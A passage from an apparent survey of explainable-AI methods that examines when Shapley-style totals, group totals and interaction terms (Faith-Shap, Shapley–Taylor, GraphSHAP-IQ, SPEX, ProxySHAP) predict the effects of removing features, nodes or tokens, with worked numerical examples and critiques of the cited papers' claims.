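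Node totals have the same limitation, because a node's motif counts depend on its neighbours. Suppose three nodes form a triangle, each contributes 1 for being in a triangle, and nothing else matters. Each node's total is 1, but deleting any one node breaks the triangle for all three, so the output falls by 3. The output of 3 comes entirely from the interaction among all three nodes, and AMIGA's totals are the equal shares that the Shapley value would give.

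*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends GNAN to hypergraphs, in which an edge can join any number of nodes, as a chemical reaction joins several substances. When its model, HGNAN, predicts something about a node, a small neural network computes each neighbour's weight from the nodes' representations. Changing one node's features could therefore change the weights of others, which would be an interaction. Feng and colleagues avoid this by storing the weights after training and reusing them. The sum is then exact, but the totals predict the effects of removal only if the weights stay fixed when the features change.

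They also ran removal tests that could have contradicted their claims, using models that judge whether a proposed reaction in a metabolic network is real. On two networks, removing the ten largest contributions from other reactions lowered the AUROC by 4.70 and 5.04 points, while removing ten at random lowered it by at most 0.02. Each contribution is a source total, so removing it lowers the logit by exactly that amount.

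The results for features were more mixed. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, removing the top 20 percent of features by HGNAN's own scores reduced the prediction by 0.502 on average, compared with 0.361 for features ranked by gradient times input and 0.074 for features chosen at random. But on two of four metabolic networks, removing the features ranked highest by gradient times input reduced the prediction more than removing HGNAN's own top features. If HGNAN's scores were exact removal effects, removing its top features should have lowered the logit the most, because the model is additive. The scores may have used a different baseline from the removals, or the ranking may have ignored their signs.

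## Does giving one total to a whole group fix the error?

SuperMAN can mix the graphs in a subset non-linearly and still give the subset an exact total, because it adds the subset's output to everything else. Other models can also give a group an exact total, as long as the group doesn't interact with anything outside it.

### Interactions that cross the boundary

Let G be a group of parts. Adding G alone to the baseline brings in every interaction whose members all belong to G:

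v(G) − v(∅) = Σ m(T), summing over all non-empty T inside G

Removing G from the full input destroys every interaction with at least one member in G:

v(N) − v(N without G) = Σ m(T), summing over all T that share a member with G

The Shapley value divides each m(T) equally among the members of T, so the Shapley values of G's members add up to

Σ m(T) · |T ∩ G| / |T|, summing over the same sets

where |T ∩ G| is the number of T's members that belong to G. The three quantities count an interaction m(T) as follows:

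| Members of T | Adding G alone | Removing G | Sum of members' Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in G | all of m(T) | all of m(T) | all of m(T) |
| some in G, some outside | none | all of m(T) | the fraction of T's members in G |
| all outside G | none | none | none |

The three differ only in the middle row. If no interaction involves features both inside and outside G, all three are equal, and removing G has the same effect whatever else is present. This is why the total of 2 for x₂ and x₃ together was exact in the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃.

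We call a group separable if adding the whole group always changes the output by the same amount. Kumar and colleagues call the game "inessential relative to" such a group. They prove that a group is separable at every input if the model is a function of the group's features plus a function of the others, and if the baseline replaces absent features independently of the present ones. If the baseline instead replaces absent features conditional on the present ones, the group must also be statistically independent of the other features.

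A group can be separable even when interactions cross its boundary, if those interactions cancel. Take the model 2x₁x₃(1 − x₂) at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, and group x₁ with x₂. Together, x₁ and x₃ raise the output to 2, but adding x₂ returns it to 0. Adding or removing x₁ and x₂ together never changes the output, so the right group total is 0. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are ⅓ and −⅔, which add up to −⅓.

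An exact group total predicts only the effect of removing the whole group. In the symptom game, fever and cough together have a total of 2, and removing both lowers the score from 2 to 0. But removing only the cough raises the score from 2 to 5. If the arthritis model's 29 blood tests were sorted into six separable groups, the group totals would predict 2⁶ = 64 of the 537 million rows of the removal game.

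### Adding up members or treating the group as one player

There are two common ways to compute a Shapley total for a group. One is to add up the members' Shapley values. The other is to treat each group as a single player that is either wholly present or wholly absent, and compute Shapley values for this smaller game. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend the smaller game, partly because it takes much less computation. Sorting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

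Suppose the output is 6 when three parts are all present and 0 otherwise. Group A contains two of the parts and group B contains the third.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of members' Shapley values | 4 | 2 |
| Each group as one player | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in output when the group is removed | 6 | 6 |

Adding up the members' totals divides a crossing interaction among the groups in proportion to how many of its members each group has, while the one-player method divides it equally among the groups it involves. Both pairs of totals are complete, but both fall short of the removal effects by a combined 6, so neither method fixes the error that crossing interactions cause.

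The two methods agree if no interaction crosses between groups, or if every interaction that does involves just two features, because both methods then split it equally between the two groups. Jullum and colleagues compared the methods on ten simulated features. For a linear model with added products of features from different groups, the methods agreed when the features were independent and diverged as the correlation rose. For curved two-feature interactions, they report a large difference even with independent features. The formulas give equal totals in that case, so the difference probably comes from error in estimating each expected output from 1,000 random draws.

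When groups are the players and payments depend on their totals, an owner can earn more by splitting a group. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies payments to people who supply training data. Each part is a piece of data, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. In the example above, groups A and B are the only two players and get 3 each. If the owner of group A registers its two parts as separate companies, there are three equal players, who get 2 each. That owner now gets 4 instead of 3, and the owner of group B gets 2 instead of 3 for the same data. Lee and colleagues call this a "shell company attack", and prove that splitting a group raises its total payment on average under a condition on how performance grows with the amount of data.

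Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's value not depend on how other people group their data. The only rule that satisfies this requirement and four axioms adapted from Shapley's is to add up the members' values. They call the requirement "faithfulness", but it is about fairness between owners. The totals of 4 and 2 satisfy it but don't match the removal effects.

For explanations, the one-player method has an advantage when features are correlated. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, discuss the model x₂x₃, which ignores x₁. Suppose all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.6, and x₃ is independent of both. At the input (1, 1, 1), the totals for the group {x₁, x₂} and for x₃ are:

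| | Independent replacement | Conditioning on present features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of members' Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Each group as one player | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, the game that treats each group as one player is the same with either kind of baseline. Putting two related inflammation markers in one group therefore makes the choice of baseline matter much less, but it does not address interactions between that group and others.

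### Overlapping groups and Sum-of-Parts

So far each part has belonged to one group. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, allow groups to overlap. They study models whose output is a sum of contributions, one for each group of features, and they measure how well these contributions match a target function when features are inserted or deleted. Absent features are set to zero. If group Gᵢ contributes αᵢ, the errors for a set S are:

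- insertion error = | v(S) − v(∅) − Σ αᵢ |, summing over the groups that lie wholly inside S
- deletion error = | v(N) − v(N without S) − Σ αᵢ |, summing over the groups that share a member with S

A group therefore counts as inserted only when all its features are present, and as deleted when any of them is missing. Pure interactions follow the same rules, so if there is one group for each set T with a non-zero pure interaction, and that group contributes exactly m(T), both errors are zero for every S.

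You et al. prove that k groups are enough for zero error on a polynomial with k terms, counting terms with the same features as one. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} contribute 1 each. Deleting x₁ removes the first group's contribution and lowers the output by 1, while deleting x₂ removes both contributions and lowers it by 2.

The number of groups depends on the baseline being zero, because a term then vanishes when any of its features is absent. With a baseline of ½ for each feature, the single term x₁x₂ at (1, 1) has pure interactions of ¼ for x₁, ¼ for x₂ and ¼ for the pair, so it needs three groups.

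Overlap also makes the totals harder to read. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the group {x₁, x₂} contributes 1, but removing both features lowers the output by 2, because x₂ also belongs to the other group. Readers have to know the counting rules and look up every group a feature belongs to. Merging the two groups avoids this, but leaves only a single total of 2 for all three features.

### Do the errors of single-feature totals grow exponentially?

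You et al. contrast these groups with models that have one contribution per feature. Their deletion example is a product of d features, all equal to 1, so deleting any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. No set of single-feature contributions can match every deletion, and linear programming gives a lower bound on the total error over all 2ᵈ subsets of features. A single product is easy to match for insertion, because contributions of zero are wrong only when every feature is present. Their insertion example is therefore a sum of two products that share a third of the features.

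They computed these bounds for up to 20 features, fitted exponential curves and conjectured that the growth continues. They conclude that models with one contribution per feature are fundamentally unable to handle high-dimensional data. The trouble is that the number of sets also grows exponentially. Suppose we give each feature in the product a contribution of 2/d. The deletion errors are then:

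| Features | Sets of features | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 |

As features are added, the total error grows but the average error per set falls. The average falls because most sets contain about half of the d features, and half of them at 2/d each add up to 1, the correct effect. In the fitted curve for the lower bound, each extra feature multiplies the total error by about 1.94 while doubling the number of sets. In the insertion example with 18 features, contributions of zero give a total error of only 128 over 262,144 sets.

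A low average error can still hide large errors on individual deletions, however. With 20 features, contributions of 2/d predict that deleting one feature lowers the output by 0.1, but the actual drop is 1. They also add up to 2 instead of 1, so they aren't complete. Shapley values of 1/d are complete, but their average error is about 0.5 for any large number of features. The bound proves that single-feature totals can't accurately describe all deletions from a product, but it doesn't show that their error on a typical deletion grows with the number of features.

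The bound also doesn't limit accuracy in the way You and colleagues suggest. The proof concerns one input, where contributions of 1/d would add up to the correct output. Their definition lets a feature's weight depend on the entire input, so a model with one contribution per feature could make every prediction correctly and still be wrong about deletions. The bound is more damaging for a GAM, because its terms can't adjust to other features and these errors would appear as wrong predictions. The features in the theorems interact because the function multiplies them. You and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "correlated features", but the theorems involve no data distribution.

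### How Sum-of-Parts learns its groups

You and colleagues then built a method, also called Sum-of-Parts, that turns an existing network into a sum over groups:

1. A group generator scores the features with an attention mechanism (a component that learns how much weight to give each feature) and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing the top-scoring 20 percent of features for that group. In photographs, a feature is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.
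2. The original network, or backbone, makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other features blanked out. Its parameters stay fixed.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight, often zero. The weights add up to 1.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the group predictions, and each group's contribution is its weight times its prediction.

Only the generator and selector need training, and they learn from the correct answers alone, without anyone labelling useful groups. You and colleagues tested the method on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC). Lower is better in every row:

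| Task | Backbone on the full input | Sum-of-Parts | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, error rate | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 |
| CosmoGrid, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| MultiRC, error rate | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Sum-of-Parts matched or beat all 14 models it was compared with, but its errors on the two image tasks were nearly three times the backbone's. The researchers made eleven of those models from existing explanation methods by giving the backbone only the highest-scoring 20 percent of features. Sum-of-Parts can combine many such groups of features. On ImageNet-S, its error was 6 percentage points lower with five groups than with two, and using more than five brought little further improvement.

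The groups seem to pick out meaningful regions. On ImageNet-S, they overlapped more with the outlines of the photographed objects than any competing method's groups did. The researchers checked that the generator wasn't encoding the class in the groups' shapes. A network that saw only the shapes guessed the class correctly 0.1 percent of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With shapes from one competing method, the figure was 13.4 percent.

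The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. You et al. report a perfect score on "fidelity", which measures whether the contributions add up to the prediction. Any model that computes its output as this sum gets a perfect score, so the score only confirms completeness.

They also tracked the prediction while gradually enlarging or shrinking the groups. Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion scores on all three tasks and the best deletion score on ImageNet-S. Its deletion score was the worst of the 12 methods on MultiRC and well behind the best on CosmoGrid. You et al. argue that the deletion test favours models that rely on few features. That is plausible, but these tests only check whether highly ranked features matter, and give little evidence about whether a contribution has the right size.

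Giving one total to a whole group may not fix the error, because the zero-error theorem concerns groups that match the terms of a polynomial. The trained groups all have the same size, and both the groups and their weights can change with the input. Suppose two groups predict 6 and 2, and each has a weight of ½. Their contributions are 3 and 1, and the output is 4. If someone blanks out the first group's features and the selector moves all its weight to the second group, the output falls by 2, although the first group's contribution was 3.

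### Choosing the groups

A single group containing every feature is always separable and its total is always exact, but that total is useless because it only restates the difference between the prediction and the base value. At the other extreme, putting fever and cough in separate groups leaves their whole interaction of −8 between the groups. A useful grouping keeps strong interactions inside groups that are small enough to interpret.

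The simplest approach is to group features by meaning. Jullum and colleagues explain a model of car-insurance claims with three groups: personal information, track record and details of the car. For a single mother of four with two children who drive, personal information raises the predicted risk most. Such groups are easy to understand, but a model can still combine features from different groups, such as a driver's age and her previous claims. Jullum and colleagues say there is "no gold standard" and suggest trying several groupings. With only three groups, one could also publish all eight rows of the group game instead of dividing up the interactions.

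Another option is to group features by statistical dependence, as Miroshnikov and colleagues do with a measure of shared information that also detects nonlinear relationships. In one simulation, two features lie on a noisy circle, so they are strongly dependent but almost uncorrelated. Clustering with the shared-information measure grouped them, while clustering by correlation did not. But features can interact in the model without being dependent in the data, so strong interactions can remain between groups.

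Any division into non-overlapping groups can be checked with little computation. The check adds each group alone to the baseline, sums the resulting changes, and subtracts that sum from v(N) − v(∅). The result is the total of all interactions that involve more than one group. When fever and cough are separate groups, it is their interaction of −8.

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, looks for the interactions directly. For every pair of features, it computes

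v(C with both) − v(C with i) − v(C with j) + v(C)

in two contexts: with all other features absent, and with all other features present. It squares the two results, averages them and ranks the pairs. It then merges the top pairs that overlap, so that pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} become the group {1, 2, 3}. For 29 blood tests, this takes at most 872 rows of the removal game.

Checking only two contexts can miss interactions. If a model with six features outputs 1 when exactly three are present and 0 otherwise, every pair appears not to interact. Tsang and colleagues assume that complicated interactions requiring a mix of present and absent features are unlikely. Archipelago found every planted interaction in their synthetic tests, but they designed those interactions to show up in the two contexts it checks.

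Each group's total in Archipelago is the effect of adding that group alone to the baseline. Tsang and colleagues compared this with the effect of removing the group from the full input. On film reviews, the totals from adding had a correlation of 0.836 with the sentiment labels people gave to phrases, compared with 0.639 for removing. These correlations measure agreement with human judgement, and the labels describe the phrases themselves rather than their effect on a whole review. In "not very bad", the phrase "very bad" is negative alone, but removing it could have quite a different effect because of "not". If every interaction falls within a group, adding and removing give the same total.

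Merging can also make groups too large. If each feature interacts with the next in a long chain, merging all the interacting pairs puts every feature in one group. Archipelago limits this by merging only a few of the strongest pairs, which leaves weaker interactions between groups.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, make this trade-off explicit. Their method, iSHAP, chooses the division into groups that minimises

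( f(x) − Σ v(Gᵢ) )² + λ · (number of pairs of features that share a group)

with the outputs shifted so that v(∅) = 0. The first term is the square of the crossing total from the cheap check, and λ sets the price of larger groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so iSHAP first tests which pairs interact on average over random contexts and considers only groups connected by such pairs. A faster version starts with single features and repeatedly merges the two groups that improve the score most. iSHAP then computes the totals by treating each group as one player.

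Xu and colleagues tested the explanations by randomly mixing the features of two cases and using the contributions from both to predict the model's output for the mixed case. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in the output, compared with 60 to 70 percent for SHAP and two other methods. This is much closer to a test of removal faithfulness than measuring agreement with human labels is, because it checks predicted outputs for altered inputs.

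The first term of the score in Xu and colleagues' iSHAP method depends on only one sum, so positive and negative interactions can cancel in it. For 2x₁x₃(1 − x₂) at (1, 1, 1), each feature alone gives 0 and the full output is also 0. Keeping the three features separate therefore gets a perfect score with no penalty, so iSHAP would leave them ungrouped. The total for x₂ would be −⅔, although removing x₂ raises the output by 2.

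## What do interaction terms add, and what do they cost?

An explanation that lists the interactions avoids this mistake. At (1, 1, 1), the model 2x₁x₃(1 − x₂) has only two non-zero pure interactions: 2 for x₁ and x₃ together, and −2 for all three features. Anyone with both numbers can see that removing x₂ takes away the −2 and leaves the 2.

Such lists get long, however. Twenty features have 20 single terms, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the complete list has over a million entries. Most methods therefore stop at a chosen order, often pairs, and need a rule for handling the larger interactions.

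### Three ways to extend the Shapley value

An explanation of order k has a term for every set of up to k parts. Its predicted output for a set S of parts is the base value plus the terms of all sets inside S. At order one, this is an ordinary additive explanation.

The usual building block is the joint effect of a set S when the parts in T are already present:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summing over all L inside S

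For a pair, this is the quantity that Archipelago computes in two contexts. The Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages it over every context:

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T), summing over all T that share no member with S

I(S) is the sum of m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over all sets T that contain S. Each term is the share of the interaction m(T) that S would get if its members counted as one player. If S is a single part, I(S) is its Shapley value.

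We can't just add the pair terms to the Shapley values. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out, the Shapley values already sum to the prediction minus the base value, so the pairs would usually make the total wrong. Three methods solve this differently:

- n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, keep I(S) for the largest sets allowed and adjust the smaller terms. At order two, each part's total loses half of every pair term that the part belongs to.
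- *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives each set below the top order its pure interaction and divides everything larger among the top-order sets. At order two, it adds the parts in a random order and credits each pair with Δ in the context of the parts that came before either member.
- Faith-Shap chooses all the terms together, as the closest fit to the removal game under SHAP's weights.

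For fever and cough, all three give 5, 5 and −8 at order two, and these values reproduce every row of the game. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the three match each other and the pure interactions if the model has no interactions above the chosen order and the baseline replaces absent features independently. They can differ only in how they handle larger interactions.

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree, for example, on the game whose output is 6 when all three parts are present and 0 otherwise. At order two, Shapley–Taylor gives each part 0 and each pair 2, while Faith-Shap gives each part −1 and each pair 3.

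| Parts present | Model | Single totals | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| any two | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Removing one part lowers the output by 6. The single totals predict a fall of 2, Shapley–Taylor predicts 4, and Faith-Shap predicts 5. Over all eight rows, the absolute errors add up to 18 for the single totals and 6 for either method's pairwise explanation. No explanation of order two can have a total error below 6, because it has no term for the three-way interaction.

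n-Shapley values match Faith-Shap in this game, but the two differ with more parts. If four parts are needed for an output of 60, n-Shapley gives −15 to each part and 20 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −12 and 18.

Tsai and colleagues prefer Faith-Shap partly because of an example with 11 workers. A single worker produces nothing, and a team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members. The full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so every Shapley value and every Shapley–Taylor term is zero, even though a team of five produces 3. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which predicts about 2.8 for a team of five but wrongly predicts 0.95 for a single worker.

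Interactions among more features are also harder to measure. Calculating the pure interaction of seven features requires adding and subtracting 128 outputs. If each output is an average over random draws from the baseline, with independent errors of similar size, the error in the interaction is about 11 times the error in one output. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial functions that consist of a single interaction, using up to a million draws. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few draws, their estimates also showed false interactions among fewer features.

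### Interactions in graph networks

Muschalik and colleagues showed that for many graph neural networks, most interaction terms are zero, and one can tell which ones before running the model. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, computes the remaining terms exactly.

Each layer of a typical graph network passes information one step along the edges, so after ℓ layers a node's representation depends only on the nodes within ℓ steps of it, which make up its receptive field. If a set S includes a node j outside node i's receptive field, adding j never changes i's representation. Each term with j in the alternating sum for m(S) therefore cancels the matching term without j, and the interaction is zero for node i.

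A linear readout adds or averages the node representations and applies fixed weights. Each pure interaction in a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the corresponding pure interactions in its terms, so the readout can't create new ones. A set of nodes can therefore interact in the prediction only if some node's receptive field contains all of them.

When a one-layer network runs on a chain of 30 nodes, each receptive field is a node and its immediate neighbours, so only sets that fit within three consecutive nodes can interact. Running the model once for each of these 116 sets, including the empty one, is enough to work out every interaction among the 30 nodes. Without knowing which sets can interact, it would take 2³⁰ runs, or about a billion. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs.

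The saving shrinks as receptive fields grow. On data about mutagenic molecules, it was roughly 100,000-fold with one layer but 100-fold with three. In a densely connected graph, one receptive field may cover the whole graph, which eliminates the saving.

One of the networks had learned to recognise benzene rings, which consist of six carbon atoms. In a 21-atom molecule containing such a ring, the largest positive pure interaction was the six-way interaction among the ring's six carbons. Opposite atoms in the ring are three bonds apart, so with a linear readout this interaction requires at least three layers.

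Pairs would capture only part of it. Suppose the six-way interaction is worth 1 and nothing else matters, so that removing any carbon lowers the output by 1:

| Explanation | Predicted fall when one carbon is removed |
|---|---|
| Single totals | 0.17 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 0.33 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 0.52 |
| n-Shapley values, order two | 0.67 |
| All pure interactions | 1 |

Pyridine has benzene's ring with one carbon replaced by nitrogen, and the network correctly classified it as not benzene. The single totals highlighted the nitrogen. But the nitrogen's pure effect was zero, so its total came from interactions with other atoms.

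A linear readout is therefore not enough to make node totals predict the effects of removing nodes, but it does limit which nodes can interact. No receptive field contains two nodes more than 2ℓ steps apart, so the effect of removing both is exactly the sum of the effects of removing each, as long as removal means replacing their features and leaving the graph intact. A disconnected piece of the graph is a separable group, with an exact total. (GNAN has no interactions between nodes' features at all.) These guarantees apply to logits but not to probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities creates interactions between distant nodes too.

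The readout can do the same. If it squares the sum of two node representations, (h₁ + h₂)² contains the product 2h₁h₂, however far apart the nodes are. Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the mutagenicity data, once with a linear readout and once with a non-linear one. Accuracy was similar, and both models' explanations by single atoms and pairs pointed to nitrogen dioxide groups, a known cause of mutations. But with the non-linear readout, the pure interactions were substantially different and extended beyond the receptive fields, which could not be seen from the similar totals. Several other methods for explaining graph networks ignore interactions outside the receptive field, which is safe only if the readout is linear.

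### When only a few interactions matter

Language models have no such limit, because attention lets distant words affect one another. For long inputs, researchers instead assume that only a few interactions are large and search for those.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search with a Fourier transform. It writes the output as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summing over all sets T

Each term equals F(T) when S contains an even number of T's members and −F(T) when it contains an odd number. F(T) is an average over all possible inputs, so noise in individual outputs largely cancels, whereas the alternating sums used for pure interactions amplify it.

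SPEX finds the large terms in three steps:

1. It runs the model on carefully chosen masked inputs, which sort the unknown terms into a few hundred buckets. If large terms are rare, many buckets contain only one.
2. It works out which features that term involves. If one switches a chosen set of words between present and masked in every input, the term changes sign only if an odd number of its members are in the chosen set. Testing 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 switches. An error-correcting code, of the kind that repairs damaged digital messages, needs about 50.
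3. It uses the terms it has found to help separate those that share a bucket, and repeats until no more appear.

For 100 features, this takes about 20,000 model calls, whereas there are 79 million sets of up to five features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. They masked parts of the inputs at random and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation could predict. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 percent better than single totals. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the single totals for "never" and "fails" were each positive, while SPEX identified the double negative as an interaction.

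SPEX also diagnosed a mistake more specifically than SHAP did. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. It wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

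Twenty thousand calls per explanation is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold. It masks words at random, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from which words are present, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the fit. In the experiments, an input with 100 features would need between 1,300 and 5,300 calls.

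ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than single totals did. Removing the features it selected also changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those selected by single totals. These totals came from a linear fit to the same masked inputs and were a stronger baseline than SHAP values, which can predict the outputs worse than guessing the average every time. One likely reason is that SHAP's weights favour inputs that are almost complete or almost empty, while random masking leaves about half the words.

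Butler and colleagues attribute the trees' success to a hierarchy in which, when a large set has a large Fourier term, so do most of the sets made by dropping one member. More than 80 percent of these smaller sets were among the top terms, and the trees did worse in simulations without a hierarchy. Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. A single pure interaction between k features produces equally large Fourier terms for all 2ᵏ subsets of them, even if the smaller sets have no pure interactions. The hierarchy therefore helps to justify the algorithm but doesn't show that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones.

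If the trees copy the model badly, the interactions describe the trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction for this. Their method, ProxySHAP, relies on the linearity of interaction indices:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of (model − trees)

It computes the first part exactly from the leaves of the trees, which is much faster than extracting Fourier terms, and estimates the second from the same masked inputs. The correction removes the trees' bias but adds noise. With n features and sets of up to k of them, the variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of model calls. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when there are far more than nᵏ⁻¹ model calls. With 100 features, that means far more than 100 calls for pairs and 10,000 for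 triples.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. Most of these tests measured how far the estimates were from the exact interaction index. Even a perfect estimate of the index can predict the effects of removals badly, as the order-two terms do for the benzene ring. The tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, come closer to measuring removal faithfulness because they insert and delete parts of the input. ProxySHAP also beat ProxySPEX and the original method for the task on these tests. The correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

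### AND and OR interactions

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a language model's output as a sum of AND interactions, which count when all their words are present, and OR interactions, which count when at least one is. They report that 50 to 150 interactions are typically enough to predict the output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt, and they treat these interactions as the model's basic "inference patterns".

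Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, support this with a theorem that the sum matches the output on every masked input. But the AND interactions are the pure interactions m(S), which recover any table of numbers, including a random one, so the exact match is not evidence of how the model works. The substantial claim is that a few interactions are enough.

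Qin and colleagues found only small errors when they kept the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions. One of their questions, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words that the method can mask, and therefore 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions. Three percent of those is still about 490. Using both kinds gives the method twice as many terms as there are outputs, so many different lists of terms fit the outputs perfectly and the method can search for a short one. For example, a single OR between two words replaces three AND terms, since x₁ OR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Because the computation grows exponentially with the number of words that can be masked, Zhang and colleagues mask only a sample of the words in a prompt.

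The interactions also change easily. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. In examples where the output stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of them still reversed or changed markedly in size.

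Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is unstable even when their answers are stable. But the decomposition could equally be the source of the instability, since an interaction between four words combines 16 outputs and can change a lot when each of them changes a little. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on new data. Most of the interactions that disappeared were large sets whose positive and negative effects cancelled. These were also less likely to occur in other models, and Zhang and colleagues call them noise. A list that includes many such terms may predict the outputs well, but its individual entries are poor evidence of how the model reasons.

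### Can people use interaction terms?

Adding a few interaction terms can make an explanation fit the model much better. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, explained how an older language model judged the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland". Separate values for each word accounted for 62 percent of the variation in the model's output on similar sentences. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 75 percent, and adding one between "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92 percent. A further interaction between those three words and "film" added only one percentage point.

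Tsang and colleagues also asked 60 people recruited online to choose between explanations with and without one interaction. For 26 of 40 sentences (65 percent), the majority preferred the explanation with the interaction. They report p = 0.029, but an exact two-sided test gives about 0.08. The experiment measured only which explanation people preferred, so the interaction may not have helped them understand the model any better.

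Later work offers little more evidence on this. For a question with a 128-sentence context, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are a plain list of text, so the overlap doesn't show that people think in terms of logical combinations. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that interactions are slow or difficult to read.

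Interaction terms make an explanation harder to use, partly because there is more to add up. With pairs included, an explanation of the arthritis model would have 29 single terms and 406 pair terms. To predict the effect of removing albumin, a doctor would have to add albumin's own term to 28 others. Software can do this instantly, so it could show the totals and calculate the effect of any removal the doctor asks about. ProxySPEX already uses its terms this way when it searches for the most influential set of words. The extra terms are most useful when each run of the model takes a lot of computation and there are many combinations to try. For one or two blood tests, it is simpler to run the model again.

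A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high levels of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies each case according to the most similar cases in its data. A sum would need very many terms to describe one of its predictions, but showing those similar cases can explain the same prediction.

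## Do per-token and per-component totals hold in language models?

Most language models are transformers, in which tokens (words or pieces of words) interact through attention, the step that moves information from one token to another. An attention head scores every token it can read, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Increasing one token's weight therefore leaves less for the others.

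### Repeating a word

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can't be an additive model of its tokens, except in trivial cases. Suppose a text consists of the word "perfect" k times. Every copy has the same vector and the same score, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k, and the weighted average is that same vector. The later steps receive the same input whatever k is, so the output for ten copies is the same as for one. But in an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, each additional copy raises the output by 1.5.

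Adding layers doesn't help, because every position holds the same vector after the first layer, so the second layer again averages identical vectors. Letting a word's weight depend on its position doesn't help either. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone. This limit comes from the architecture itself, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems, which limit what totals reveal about many kinds of model.

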